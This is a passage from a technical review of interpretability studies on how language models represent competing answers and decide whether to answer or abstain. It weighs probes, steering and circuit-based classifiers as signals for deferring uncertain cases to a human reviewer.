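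These two heads attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues then multiplied by 5 the one attention weight in each head that links the last position to the false word. This changed only two of the network's 33,264 attention values, but it raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, a much larger model, changing three weights raised the share from 30% to 50%.

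### Whether the heads suppress falsehoods or copies

A head that suppressed only false statements would be useful to a monitor, because its activity would show that a claim in the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether heads do this by making the prompt's first sentence true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple", before repeating the start of the sentence. Strengthening heads that target falsehoods should do little harm here, but GPT-2's share of true answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the weights by 5, and below 70% at 10. Pythia's share also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong continuations were mostly "the" or "also". The heads apparently suppress the copying of earlier text, whether or not it is true.

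Some of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as when the prompt asks who makes the "Honda Aviator". With the weights multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither candidate, so weakening "Google" is not enough to make the model answer "Apple". The difference was much smaller in Pythia, which seems to recall more facts.

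A second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found a problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model knew. But without the false statement, the true token was GPT-2's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so in nearly half of them the model may have had no strong true answer to compete with the false one. For Pythia the figure was 9,137. The main findings held on both models after Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly.

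These findings held less well on a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false token, while support for the true token was spread over many heads. Switching off the head that favoured the false token, or strengthening the top two that favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either newer models spread this computation over more heads, or the logit lens fails to identify the heads that matter.

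The wording of the prompt had as much effect as the changes to the network. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the true answer 50% of the time, compared with 5% for the original format. Campregher and colleagues raised the rate of true answers from 4% to 22% just by splitting the false statement into two sentences. They also found heads in Pythia that favour the true answer in some subject areas and the false one in others. A monitor built on a few heads would therefore need testing on every kind of prompt it is meant to cover.

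### Probes that detect a clash between sources

Researchers can probe for conflict without identifying the attention heads responsible. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first recorded how a model answered questions when given no documents. They then asked the same questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the model's original answer, and trained probes on the hidden state just before the new answer to tell the two cases apart.

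In Llama3-8B, the probes for conflict were no better than chance in the early layers, improved from about the eighth, and peaked at layer 14 with an accuracy of about 90%. A second set of probes, which predicted whether the model would rely on the passage or its memory, improved until layer 16. Information about the conflict therefore becomes readable slightly before information about which source the model will use. Between layers 20 and 30, the hidden states' values were also more skewed when the model relied on the passage. SPARE, a follow-up method, uses sparse autoencoder features to steer which source the model relies on.

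The probe's output could signal conflict before the model writes anything, with almost no extra computation. But the probe separates two kinds of passage, which isn't quite the same as detecting two strong answers. NQSwap, the main dataset, creates contradicting passages by replacing one name with another. A passage about Paris with "Paris" swapped for another city may affect the network in unusual ways that have nothing to do with a rival answer. The probe would also detect a contradiction if the passage had completely displaced the model's own answer.

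Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, used more natural material. Their dataset has 5,781 cases in which the supplied texts contradict one another, across six types of conflict. Three have a correct answer: misinformation, faulty inference, and statements that were true at different times. The other three call for a balanced summary: differing opinions, people or places that share a name, and compatible answers that differ only in detail, such as a general diagnosis and a more specific one.

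For each type of conflict, Yang and colleagues trained probes to separate conflicting inputs from consistent versions. Most types reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a 20-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Conflicts over dates and shared names became detectable in earlier layers than misinformation and faulty inference. These scores measure how well a probe detects conflict between texts, not error. In three of the six types neither text has to be wrong, so an alarm based on such a probe would sometimes call in a human when there is no error to correct.

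Even when the hidden states contain this information, the model may use it poorly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 19.5% of the date questions correctly, though date conflicts were among the easiest for the probes to find. Yang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the order of the texts. In the shared-name cases, which had about three texts each, the first text accounted for 69% of the influence on the summary. They raised Llama's accuracy on dates to 38.7% by steering its hidden states toward the average of those it produces for each text alone, but the same method raised the 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those questions only from 63.2% to 64.1%.

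A contradiction in the input doesn't always affect the reasoning. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective conflict, which exists between the model's sources of information, from effective conflict, which influences a particular step of reasoning. They gave about 2,500 problems, each with one planted contradiction, to each of three models that read both pictures and text. The contradiction became effective in 78% to 90% of the written chains of reasoning, depending on the model. The rest would still be counted as conflicts in a dataset, even though the contradiction apparently never affected the reasoning.

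Tang and colleagues' probes could also distinguish the types of conflict: picture against memory, picture against text, and memory against text. Simple linear probes had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99 when scored by the highest value within each marked stretch of text. They did worse on individual tokens, and in one test the probe missed 47% of those marked as conflicting. A language model had marked the conflicts by reading the written reasoning, so the labels cover conflict that was visible in the text. High scores therefore don't show that the probe would find conflict that the text conceals, and finding such conflict would be the main reason to monitor hidden states.

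### Choosing a document without mentioning the other

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave two very small models, Qwen 0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year Ireland became independent. The models often answered from one document without mentioning the other. Even when the prompt told Qwen to describe any disagreement before answering, it did so in only 35.3% of cases, and it left the question open in only 22.4%.

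To find the choice inside the network, Assefa and Cho averaged Qwen's hidden states separately over the cases where it answered from document 1 and those where it answered from document 2, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the residual stream, and a new hidden state's position along it indicates which document the model is using, with an AUROC of 0.994. Swapping the order of the documents hardly affected the result, so the direction doesn't just reflect which document came first or which one was true.

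Without steering, Qwen used document 2 in 51.5% of cases. Steering along this direction toward document 2 raised the share to 74.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction with the same strength left it between 51% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, where steering changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

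Qwen's choice of document and whether it mentions the disagreement seem to depend on different things in the network. The best signal for whether it mentions the disagreement appears at layer 17, before the response begins, while the choice of document is clearest at layer 13, during the answer. Assefa and Cho took 109 cases in which Qwen had not followed the instruction to describe the conflict. Steering it toward disclosure made it acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of them, and also steering it away from one-sided answers raised this to 46.

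The document signal is limited as an alarm because it is much weaker at the end of the prompt and becomes reliable only as the model produces the answer. By then one candidate has largely won, so the signal mainly indicates which side the model took. The size of the signal that certain feed-forward neurons write along this direction may be a better measure of conflict, since it was larger when the documents disagreed than when they agreed or when there was only one document. A retrieval system could also compare the two documents directly and flag the contradiction without access to hidden states. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a one-sided answer is poor evidence that the model's sources agree, even when the model has been told to report disagreement.

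### Measuring how strongly each answer is represented

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete attempt to measure two candidate answers separately. The study tests one proposed indicator of consciousness, and the researchers stress that meeting it wouldn't prove a model conscious. They use "belief" to mean a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true. For this report's purposes, that is the same as a candidate answer in the hidden states.

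Their measure uses a method called Patchscopes, which has the model put its own hidden states into words. They take a hidden state from one run and insert it into a second run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model goes on to write about Paris, the hidden state counts as containing Paris. They repeat this for several insertion points, and the score ψ is 1 if any of the resulting texts mentions the answer and 0 if none does. Belief Dominance is the average over all *N* tokens of the model's written reasoning and all *L* layers examined:

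BD(*b*) = (1 / (*N* × *L*)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(*h*ᵢₗ, *b*)

where *h*ᵢₗ is the hidden state at token *i* and layer *l*, and *b* is the answer. The dominance difference compares two answers:

BDDiff = BD(*b*₁) − BD(*b*₂)

For example, suppose a stretch of reasoning has 10 tokens and the researchers examine 4 layers, giving 40 hidden states. If 24 of them yield Paris and 10 yield New York, the two dominance scores are 0.60 and 0.25, and the difference is 0.35 in favour of Paris. One hidden state can count for both answers, so the scores don't have to add up to 1.

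Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.3 70B, Gemma-3 27B and Qwen3 4B. Theirs is one of the few studies of internal conflict to use a model of 70 billion parameters. One task used factual questions from CounterFact that the model answered correctly when nothing interfered. The other used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen". They gave this second task only to the two larger models, because Qwen mostly answered it without writing any reasoning. The table shows the median dominance difference on the factual questions, where a positive number favours the true answer.

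| Addition to the question | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Neutral mention of the false answer | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| False answer stated as fact | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| False answer credited to an anonymous Reddit post | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| False answer credited to Encyclopedia Britannica | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| False answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | 0.26 | −0.01 |
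| False answer, with an instruction to trust the user | 0.12 | −0.49 |

As expected, a claim shifts the scores far more than a mention does, and a respectable source shifts them more than an anonymous one. The absolute values mean less, because the researchers counted only the layers with the clearest signal and the tokens at which at least one answer appeared. Counting every token reduces Llama's score from 0.61 to 0.15.

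The sign of the difference matched the model's final answer in 90% of cases. A logit lens over the same layers matched it in 73.6%, and counting how often each answer appeared in the written reasoning matched it in 72.8%, so the measure captures more than how often each answer was mentioned. However, a monitor has to detect whether the final answer is wrong, and it doesn't have to predict that answer because it can wait and read it.

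On that question, the results are discouraging for a simple conflict alarm, because one that goes off when both answers are strong would tend to flag correct answers and miss errors. In 64% of the cases where a model resisted the false claim and answered correctly, the false answer had been strongly represented during the reasoning but left no trace in the final logits. This is very close to the late switch, in which an earlier rival disappears before the output, and here the switch led to a correct answer. When models adopted the false answer, the true one had usually almost vanished from the hidden states.

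### Steering between the two answers

To test whether these representations affect the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a hidden state that contained only the losing answer and added it to the network at every tenth token of the reasoning. They counted a success whenever the gap between the two answers' final logits moved in the intended direction. The success rate ranged from 66.7% to 85.4% across tasks and the two larger models, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a control test on Llama, adding the losing answer's hidden state succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 53% for random noise and 42% for an unrelated hidden state.

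Steering can succeed in this sense without changing the model's answer. With slightly stronger steering, the final answer flipped in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% for noise and 6.5% for an unrelated state. Some of those flips could have happened because steering also changed the written reasoning, but when the researchers forced the model to repeat its original reasoning word for word, 19% of answers still flipped. This is good evidence that the represented answers influence the decision directly, even if they usually don't determine it.

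If a model could report how strongly it represents each answer, a monitor might not need to read its hidden states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models 30 labelled examples and asked them to rate how dominant an answer was in their own hidden states, as low, medium or high. On the factual questions, Llama and Gemma were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Each model predicted its own levels better than the other model's, and injecting the false answer changed the ratings in the expected direction. But on the pronoun task, Llama was barely better than chance. The reports contain some information about the hidden states, but far too little to replace measuring them.

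### A score for conflict itself

The same study includes a score that follows the definition of internal conflict closely. At each token, let φ₁ and φ₂ be the shares of layers in which the two answers appear. Then

conflict = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

If both answers appear in 60% of layers, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.36. If one appears in 90% and the other in 10%, it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. Two answers at 20% each score only 0.04, so the score is high only when both answers appear in many layers and in similar proportions. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

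Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues computed the level of conflict for 300 factual questions in which the user suggested a false answer. The prompt also told the model whether to trust the user or its own knowledge if the two conflicted. The researchers then compared the third of responses with the lowest conflict to the third with the highest.

| Model and instruction | User's answer adopted, low conflict | User's answer adopted, high conflict |
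| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, trust the user | 39% | 53% |
| Llama, trust own knowledge | 11% | 7% |
| Qwen, trust the user | 28% | 41% |
| Qwen, trust own knowledge | 35% | 30% |

Both models followed the instruction more often when conflict was high. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that models may track their own conflict and use it to regulate their behaviour. For Llama, the contrast between the two instructions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039), and the result was clearer when the researchers used only questions that fell into the same conflict group under both instructions. Taken alone, the drop from 11% to 7% is four answers in a hundred and could easily be chance. Gemma provided no test of the contrast because it adopted the user's answer every time it was told to trust the user.

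They then intervened on Llama, raising the conflict score by adding hidden states containing both answers while leaving the written reasoning unchanged. They used only questions that Llama had originally answered correctly. The answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the user, and in 1.4% when it favoured the model's own knowledge. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. A correct answer already goes against an instruction to trust the user, so any disturbance may overturn it more easily.

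The meaning of the conflict score depends on the instruction. Because the user's answer was always false, high conflict came with more false answers when the model was told to trust the user and fewer when it was told to trust itself. A fixed rule that sends high-conflict cases to a person would therefore catch more errors than average under the first instruction and fewer under the second.

### Conflict in a picture

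In Hu's Stroop experiment, an image contains both answers, the colour of the ink and the colour that the word names. Removing conflict-related features from one model made it err far more often on mismatched words, but not all of these errors involved giving the wrong colour. The model sometimes wrote "ink" repeatedly instead of naming the second colour, which it had never done before the removal. The features may well contribute to the task in general, and to handling conflict only as part of that.

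Hu also looked for the two answers separately. Seeing the colour red and reading the word "RED" activated different but partly overlapping groups of features. The group for the word was larger in the early layers and the group for the colour was larger in the late ones, as one might expect if the model processes the word before the ink colour. Comparing the activity of the two groups would measure conflict more directly than the group Hu removed, although the overlap would make the measure less precise. Another limitation is that the feature decomposition came from the underlying language model, before training on pictures had altered its weights.

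### What planted conflicts leave out

Nearly all of these experiments ensure that the model's answer has a strong competitor. Ortu et al., Zhao et al. and Steinmetz Yalon et al. all start with an answer the model gives without interference, then add a different one to the prompt. Errors the model makes without such prompting are often different. In the confident errors that Huang et al. studied, the correct answer rarely ranked near the top, so the wrong answer had little competition. Even a measure that perfectly detects the conflict between Paris and New York could find none in such cases.

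The researchers also know both candidate answers in advance. Belief Dominance checks whether a text mentions Paris or New York, which takes hundreds of insertions per token. On an ordinary question, a monitor would first have to find the candidates. It could sample several answers from the model and track those, but this would miss a rival answer that the final layers always suppress, as in the late switch.

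Conflicts are also planted in these datasets far more often than they are likely to occur in use. Tang and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often conflict occurs. The difference matters for deferral because a larger share of a probe's alarms are false when conflicts are rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of conflicts and wrongly flags 10% of other cases. In a dataset where half the cases contain a conflict, 10% of its alarms are false. If only 200 of an insurer's 10,000 claims contain one, the probe flags 180 of those and 980 of the others, so about 84% of its alarms are false.

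When a planted conflict is between the model's memory and a document, a system can also detect it by asking the question with and without the document and comparing the answers. A probe avoids the second call, but it doesn't detect anything that comparing the outputs couldn't. Reading the hidden states would be most useful for unprompted errors, where there is no document to remove. The natural test would be to train a conflict probe on planted cases and measure its AUROC on ordinary mistakes, with output confidence as the comparison.

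## Interventions on the decision to answer or abstain

The experiments with planted conflicts set one answer against another, but a model can also decline to answer. Passing every abstention to a person would be a good deferral rule only if the internal signals behind abstention track error. Probes can show that a signal accompanies abstention, but to test whether it causes abstention, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

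Two invented cases show how a contest between answering and abstaining differs from one between two answers. In both, a model can choose Canberra, Sydney or an option to abstain:

| Case | Canberra | Sydney | Abstain | Gap between the two answers | Gap between the best answer and abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival answer | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Reluctance to answer | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

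The two most detailed studies of abstention both measure the gap in the last column. A monitor built on that gap would flag the second case but miss the first, which is the case that has internal conflict as this report defines it.

### Confidence as a predictor of abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment that tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

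In the first phase, the models had to pick an answer. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it by dividing the logits by a constant fitted on 1,000 other questions. In a separate call, they also asked each model to rate its answer on a ten-step verbal scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Since the models couldn't abstain in this phase, neither score could reflect a decision to abstain.

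The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions and was right on 69.1% of the rest, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Kumaran and colleagues then modelled the probability of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × ease)

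where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and confidence is the calibrated score from the first phase. Ease is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right. Setting the probability to one half and solving for confidence gives the model's implicit threshold:

threshold = −(β₀ + β₂ × ease) / β₁

For Gemma, the fitted values of β₀, β₁ and β₂ are 2.69, −5.58 and −0.84. At the average ease of 0.66, the threshold is (2.69 − 0.55) / 5.58, or 0.38. The threshold is soft, since the formula predicts that Gemma abstains on 61% of questions at a confidence of 0.30 and still on 34% at 0.50. The other thresholds were higher, at 0.68 for Qwen, 0.74 for DeepSeek and 0.77 for GPT-4o. (The coefficients printed for GPT-4o with confidence as the only predictor imply 0.56, so that last figure is doubtful.)

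Confidence predicted abstention much better than the ease of the question, its topic and wording, or how readily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. In GPT-4o, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of any alternative. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit from 0 to 1) of only 0.106, so whether GPT-4o abstains on a given question also depends heavily on other factors.

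In this phase, both models' choices among the answers were less stable when they abstained. When Gemma answered, its top option from the first phase was still the strongest of the four real options 77.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% when it abstained. For DeepSeek, the figures were 91.7% and 67.4%. This instability could be a sign of conflict between answers, but a top option with a small lead is also easier to displace when the prompt changes. None of the interventions tested whether the instability causes abstention.

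### Steering Gemma toward and away from abstaining

The third phase needed access to hidden states, so Kumaran and colleagues ran it only on Gemma. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly, they computed

*m* = highest probability among the four answers − probability of abstaining

They ranked the questions by *m* and took 25 from near the top and 25 from near the bottom, balancing how often the model had chosen each option number. In the high group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. They subtracted the low group's average hidden state from the high group's to get a steering vector, then added this vector or its opposite to the hidden states while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. The strongest version was only 6% of the typical length of the hidden state.

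Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, with both figures averaged over layers 30 to 40. This is evidence that something in the middle of the network controls abstention.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered under the most cautious setting and 53.7% under the boldest. Together with the abstention rates, these figures imply that the additional answers under the boldest setting were right about 51% of the time. If a system used the most cautious setting and passed its abstentions to a person, about half of the reviewer's extra work would go into questions that Gemma could have answered correctly.

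Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect came through each of two routes. Steering might shift probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and it might also change the policy, meaning how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. The first route accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the second for 26.2%, and controlling for question difficulty made little difference. They conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

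That conclusion is less secure than the steering result. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was most probable. The first route measures the change in the gap between the best answer and that option, which is close to measuring the outcome itself. The steering vector also comes from that gap, so it may encode a tendency to choose the fifth option as much as confidence in an answer. Belief Dominance steering pushed models between two specific answers, so it is closer to a test of conflict.

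### Telling a model when to abstain

In the fourth phase, the models were instructed to estimate privately how likely they were to be right and to choose the fifth option if the estimate fell below a threshold *T*, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The prompt described this option as asking an all-knowing model for advice, so the phase resembles escalation, although no adviser replied.

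All four models abstained more as *T* rose, but most didn't apply it literally. Kumaran and colleagues added *T* to the logistic formula and calculated how many points of threshold one point of confidence offsets. A model that follows the instruction exactly would have a value of 1. DeepSeek came close at 1.05, while Gemma had 0.66, Qwen 1.49 and GPT-4o 1.80. GPT-4o also had a strong general tendency to abstain. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

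Gemma's behaviour depended heavily on wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. A developer who writes a threshold into a prompt should therefore measure how the model responds to it. Raising the threshold may also bring little benefit, since a ten-point increase improved the accuracy of the answers GPT-4o still gave by only about one point.

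### Hidden states predicted abstention better than error

The most important result for deferral is that probes trained on Gemma's hidden states from just before it answered in the first phase predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of at most 0.59. Calibrated output confidence, which takes almost no extra work to obtain, had an AUROC of 0.62. Kumaran and colleagues also report 0.81 for the same confidence score on the calibration questions, a gap too large to be chance. If 0.81 is the right figure, the probes compare even less well.

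The same hidden states were much more informative about abstention. After the analysis controlled for both kinds of confidence, the probabilities of all four options, their entropy and the margin between the top two, the remaining signal still predicted whether Gemma would abstain in the second phase, with an AUROC of 0.75. So the hidden states contain information about abstention that neither a narrow margin nor high entropy explains. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what this information is. It doesn't seem to be knowledge of the right answer, because the correctness probe's signal, once the two confidence scores were accounted for, predicted abstention no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

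Verbal confidence shows the same separation. It was worse than calibrated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75), yet it improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. The models therefore seem to abstain partly on the basis of a signal only weakly related to error. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly found a representation in the hidden states of the newer Gemma 4 that strongly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain, and that was nearly orthogonal to the representation of correctness. Steering toward low verbal confidence raised abstention, so the signal affects behaviour.

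These results come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single number, without written reasoning. Models that reason first may produce better signals, for instance when they check a step and find a mistake.

### Dividing the decision among components

Steering shows that a direction affects the model's behavior, but not which parts of the network write along it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions concern unsolved problems or future events in the first dataset, come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer in the second, and lack one of several necessary documents in the third. The study covers only failures to abstain on unanswerable questions, not wrong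 answers to answerable ones, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the decision before the model writes anything. They collected 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstaining tokens

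A positive Δ favours answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The formula uses only the strongest answering token, so Δ does not depend on how close the second-strongest answer is.

The margin ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.811. But Δ was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

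Like the logits that Ortu and colleagues analysed for true and false answers, the margin is a sum of contributions from the attention heads and feed-forward steps:

Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

Each *v* is one component's output measured along the difference between the two leading tokens' directions, and κ covers the input and any constants.

In one example, Llama 3.2 3B had to say whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama answered yes. The dataset labels this as an open research question, but such questions are hard to label, and many people would call the answer fair. The margin was +7.94. The feed-forward step in layer 19 alone contributed +8.27, while those in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73, too little to reverse the decision.

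To find the components that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then trained the gates twice more, each time starting from those values, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. For most of the irrelevant components, the gate moved in whichever direction it was pushed. They classified a component as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

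They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight, which make up the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, depending on the model, with a median of 5.2%. The sum of the circuit's contributions had the same sign as the full margin in 88% of cases.

The names of the two groups can be misleading, because the gates respond to differences between answerable and unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes toward answering in both cases, but the procedure classes it as abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps the model distinguish the two kinds of question.

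### Early commitment and late correction

On unanswerable questions, total support for answering rose through the first 80% of the network whether or not the model eventually abstained. When the model abstained, the total then fell sharply below zero. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the network, then also fell. This resembles the late switch between two answers, except that the late layers favour abstaining over any answer.

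The positions of the components fit this pattern. In the first 60% of the network, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones by 2.7 to 1 on average, and in the first 80% by 1.8 to 1. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the average depths of the two groups differed by only about 2% of the network.

Nguyen and colleagues then switched off each group of components. Without the abstention-promoting components, on average across the ten models, 17.1% of cases changed from abstaining to answering and 7.8% changed the other way, roughly as expected. But the effect varied widely between models. Over 40% of cases changed to answering in Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, while in four models more cases changed to abstaining than to answering.

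Switching off the commitment-promoting components unexpectedly made the models answer more often. In 31.7% of cases they changed from abstaining to answering, and in only 3.4% they changed the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when Nguyen and colleagues switched off the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, so their name describes only part of what they do.

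Amplifying the components gave more regular results. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the outputs of one group at a time by up to 3. The table shows the average rates of the two errors.

| Change | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

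Each intervention reduces one error and increases the other by about as much. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the overall error rate is 30.8% without intervention, 31.4% in the second row and 30.6% in the third. Amplification makes a model answer more or less often, much as moving a threshold would, but doesn't make it better at choosing when to abstain.

Multiplying the outputs of the commitment-promoting components by 100 or more nearly eliminated needless abstentions. But when the abstention-promoting components were amplified, the models still answered about 26% of the unanswerable questions, even at a factor of 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the late correction is inherently too weak to guarantee abstention. At such strengths, however, the amplified output overwhelms nearly everything else in the residual stream, so the network's behavior may reveal little about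 how it normally works.

### A classifier built on the circuit

The circuit was more useful for predicting whether a question is answerable than for controlling whether the model answers. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to make this prediction from the contributions of the circuit's components (16 to 64 numbers per model) and a few summary statistics. They compared it with other methods on the half of the questions held out from training. The figures are averages over ten models and three datasets.

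| Method | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.529 | 54.9% |
| Classifier on random components outside the circuit | 0.757 | 69.4% |
| Commit-abstain margin, abstaining below zero | 0.782 | 69.2% |
| HaMI, a classifier on full hidden states | 0.838 | 79.2% |
| Classifier on the circuit | 0.864 | 81.4% |

Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Of the methods in the table, it comes closest to measuring competition between answers, but it barely separated answerable from unanswerable questions. A model can presumably give the same unsupported answer ten times, so there may be no measure of conflict between answers that would catch failures on unanswerable questions.

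The classifier does better than the margin because it keeps the contributions separate instead of adding them up. A logistic regression on the same inputs reached 79.8% accuracy, so most of the gain comes from the inputs and little from the neural network.

In one case, Ministral 3B read a passage stating that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament. The question asked many of whose key figures had returned, which the passage doesn't say. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, strongly in favour of abstaining, but the rest of the network brought the full margin to +1.37, and the model answered. The classifier correctly gave the question only a 0.167 probability of being answerable, but the case also shows that components outside the circuit can decide the outcome.

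The classifier cut the rate of false abstentions, where the model declines an answerable question, from 0.320 to 0.127. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the accuracy figures imply that the rate of hallucination, where the model answers an unanswerable question, fell only from 0.296 to about 0.245. Some of the drop in false abstentions may come from the cut-off, which Nguyen and colleagues tuned for the classifier but fixed at zero for the margin, though the gain in AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

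The classifier's accuracy varied considerably between datasets. It was 92.3% on questions about unsolved problems and future events, which may often be recognisable from their wording. It was 77.4% when a document was missing, and 74.5% when the passage didn't contain the answer. The last two cases are closer to what an insurer or a hospital would face, where a question looks routine but the file lacks a necessary fact.

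The method transferred fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues applied the trained classifiers to two new datasets without further training. They also added two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, for which they located new circuits and trained new classifiers. The classifier beat the margin in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy rose from 87.0% to 91.6% on HotpotQA, where distracting passages replace the ones that contain the answer, and from 67.0% to 76.1% on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions have no definite answer. The gain for the two larger models was 6.3 points, close to the overall average of 6.9.

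### Recognising an unanswerable question without abstaining

The classifier's advantage over the margin suggests that hidden states carry information about answerability that models don't fully use when deciding whether to abstain. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. They gave two models passages with questions and subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, much as Assefa and Cho did for the choice of document. The difference defines a direction, and a new question's position along it is its unanswerability score.

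The score detected 84% of unanswerable questions in Llama-3-8B and 82% in Gemma-3-12B. The models declined fewer on their own, even when prompted to abstain if the passage lacked the answer. On datasets other than the one used to find the direction, the share detected fell by 7.4 points, compared with 30.2 for a trained classifier. The best cut-off varied between datasets, so a developer would need some labelled examples from each new setting.

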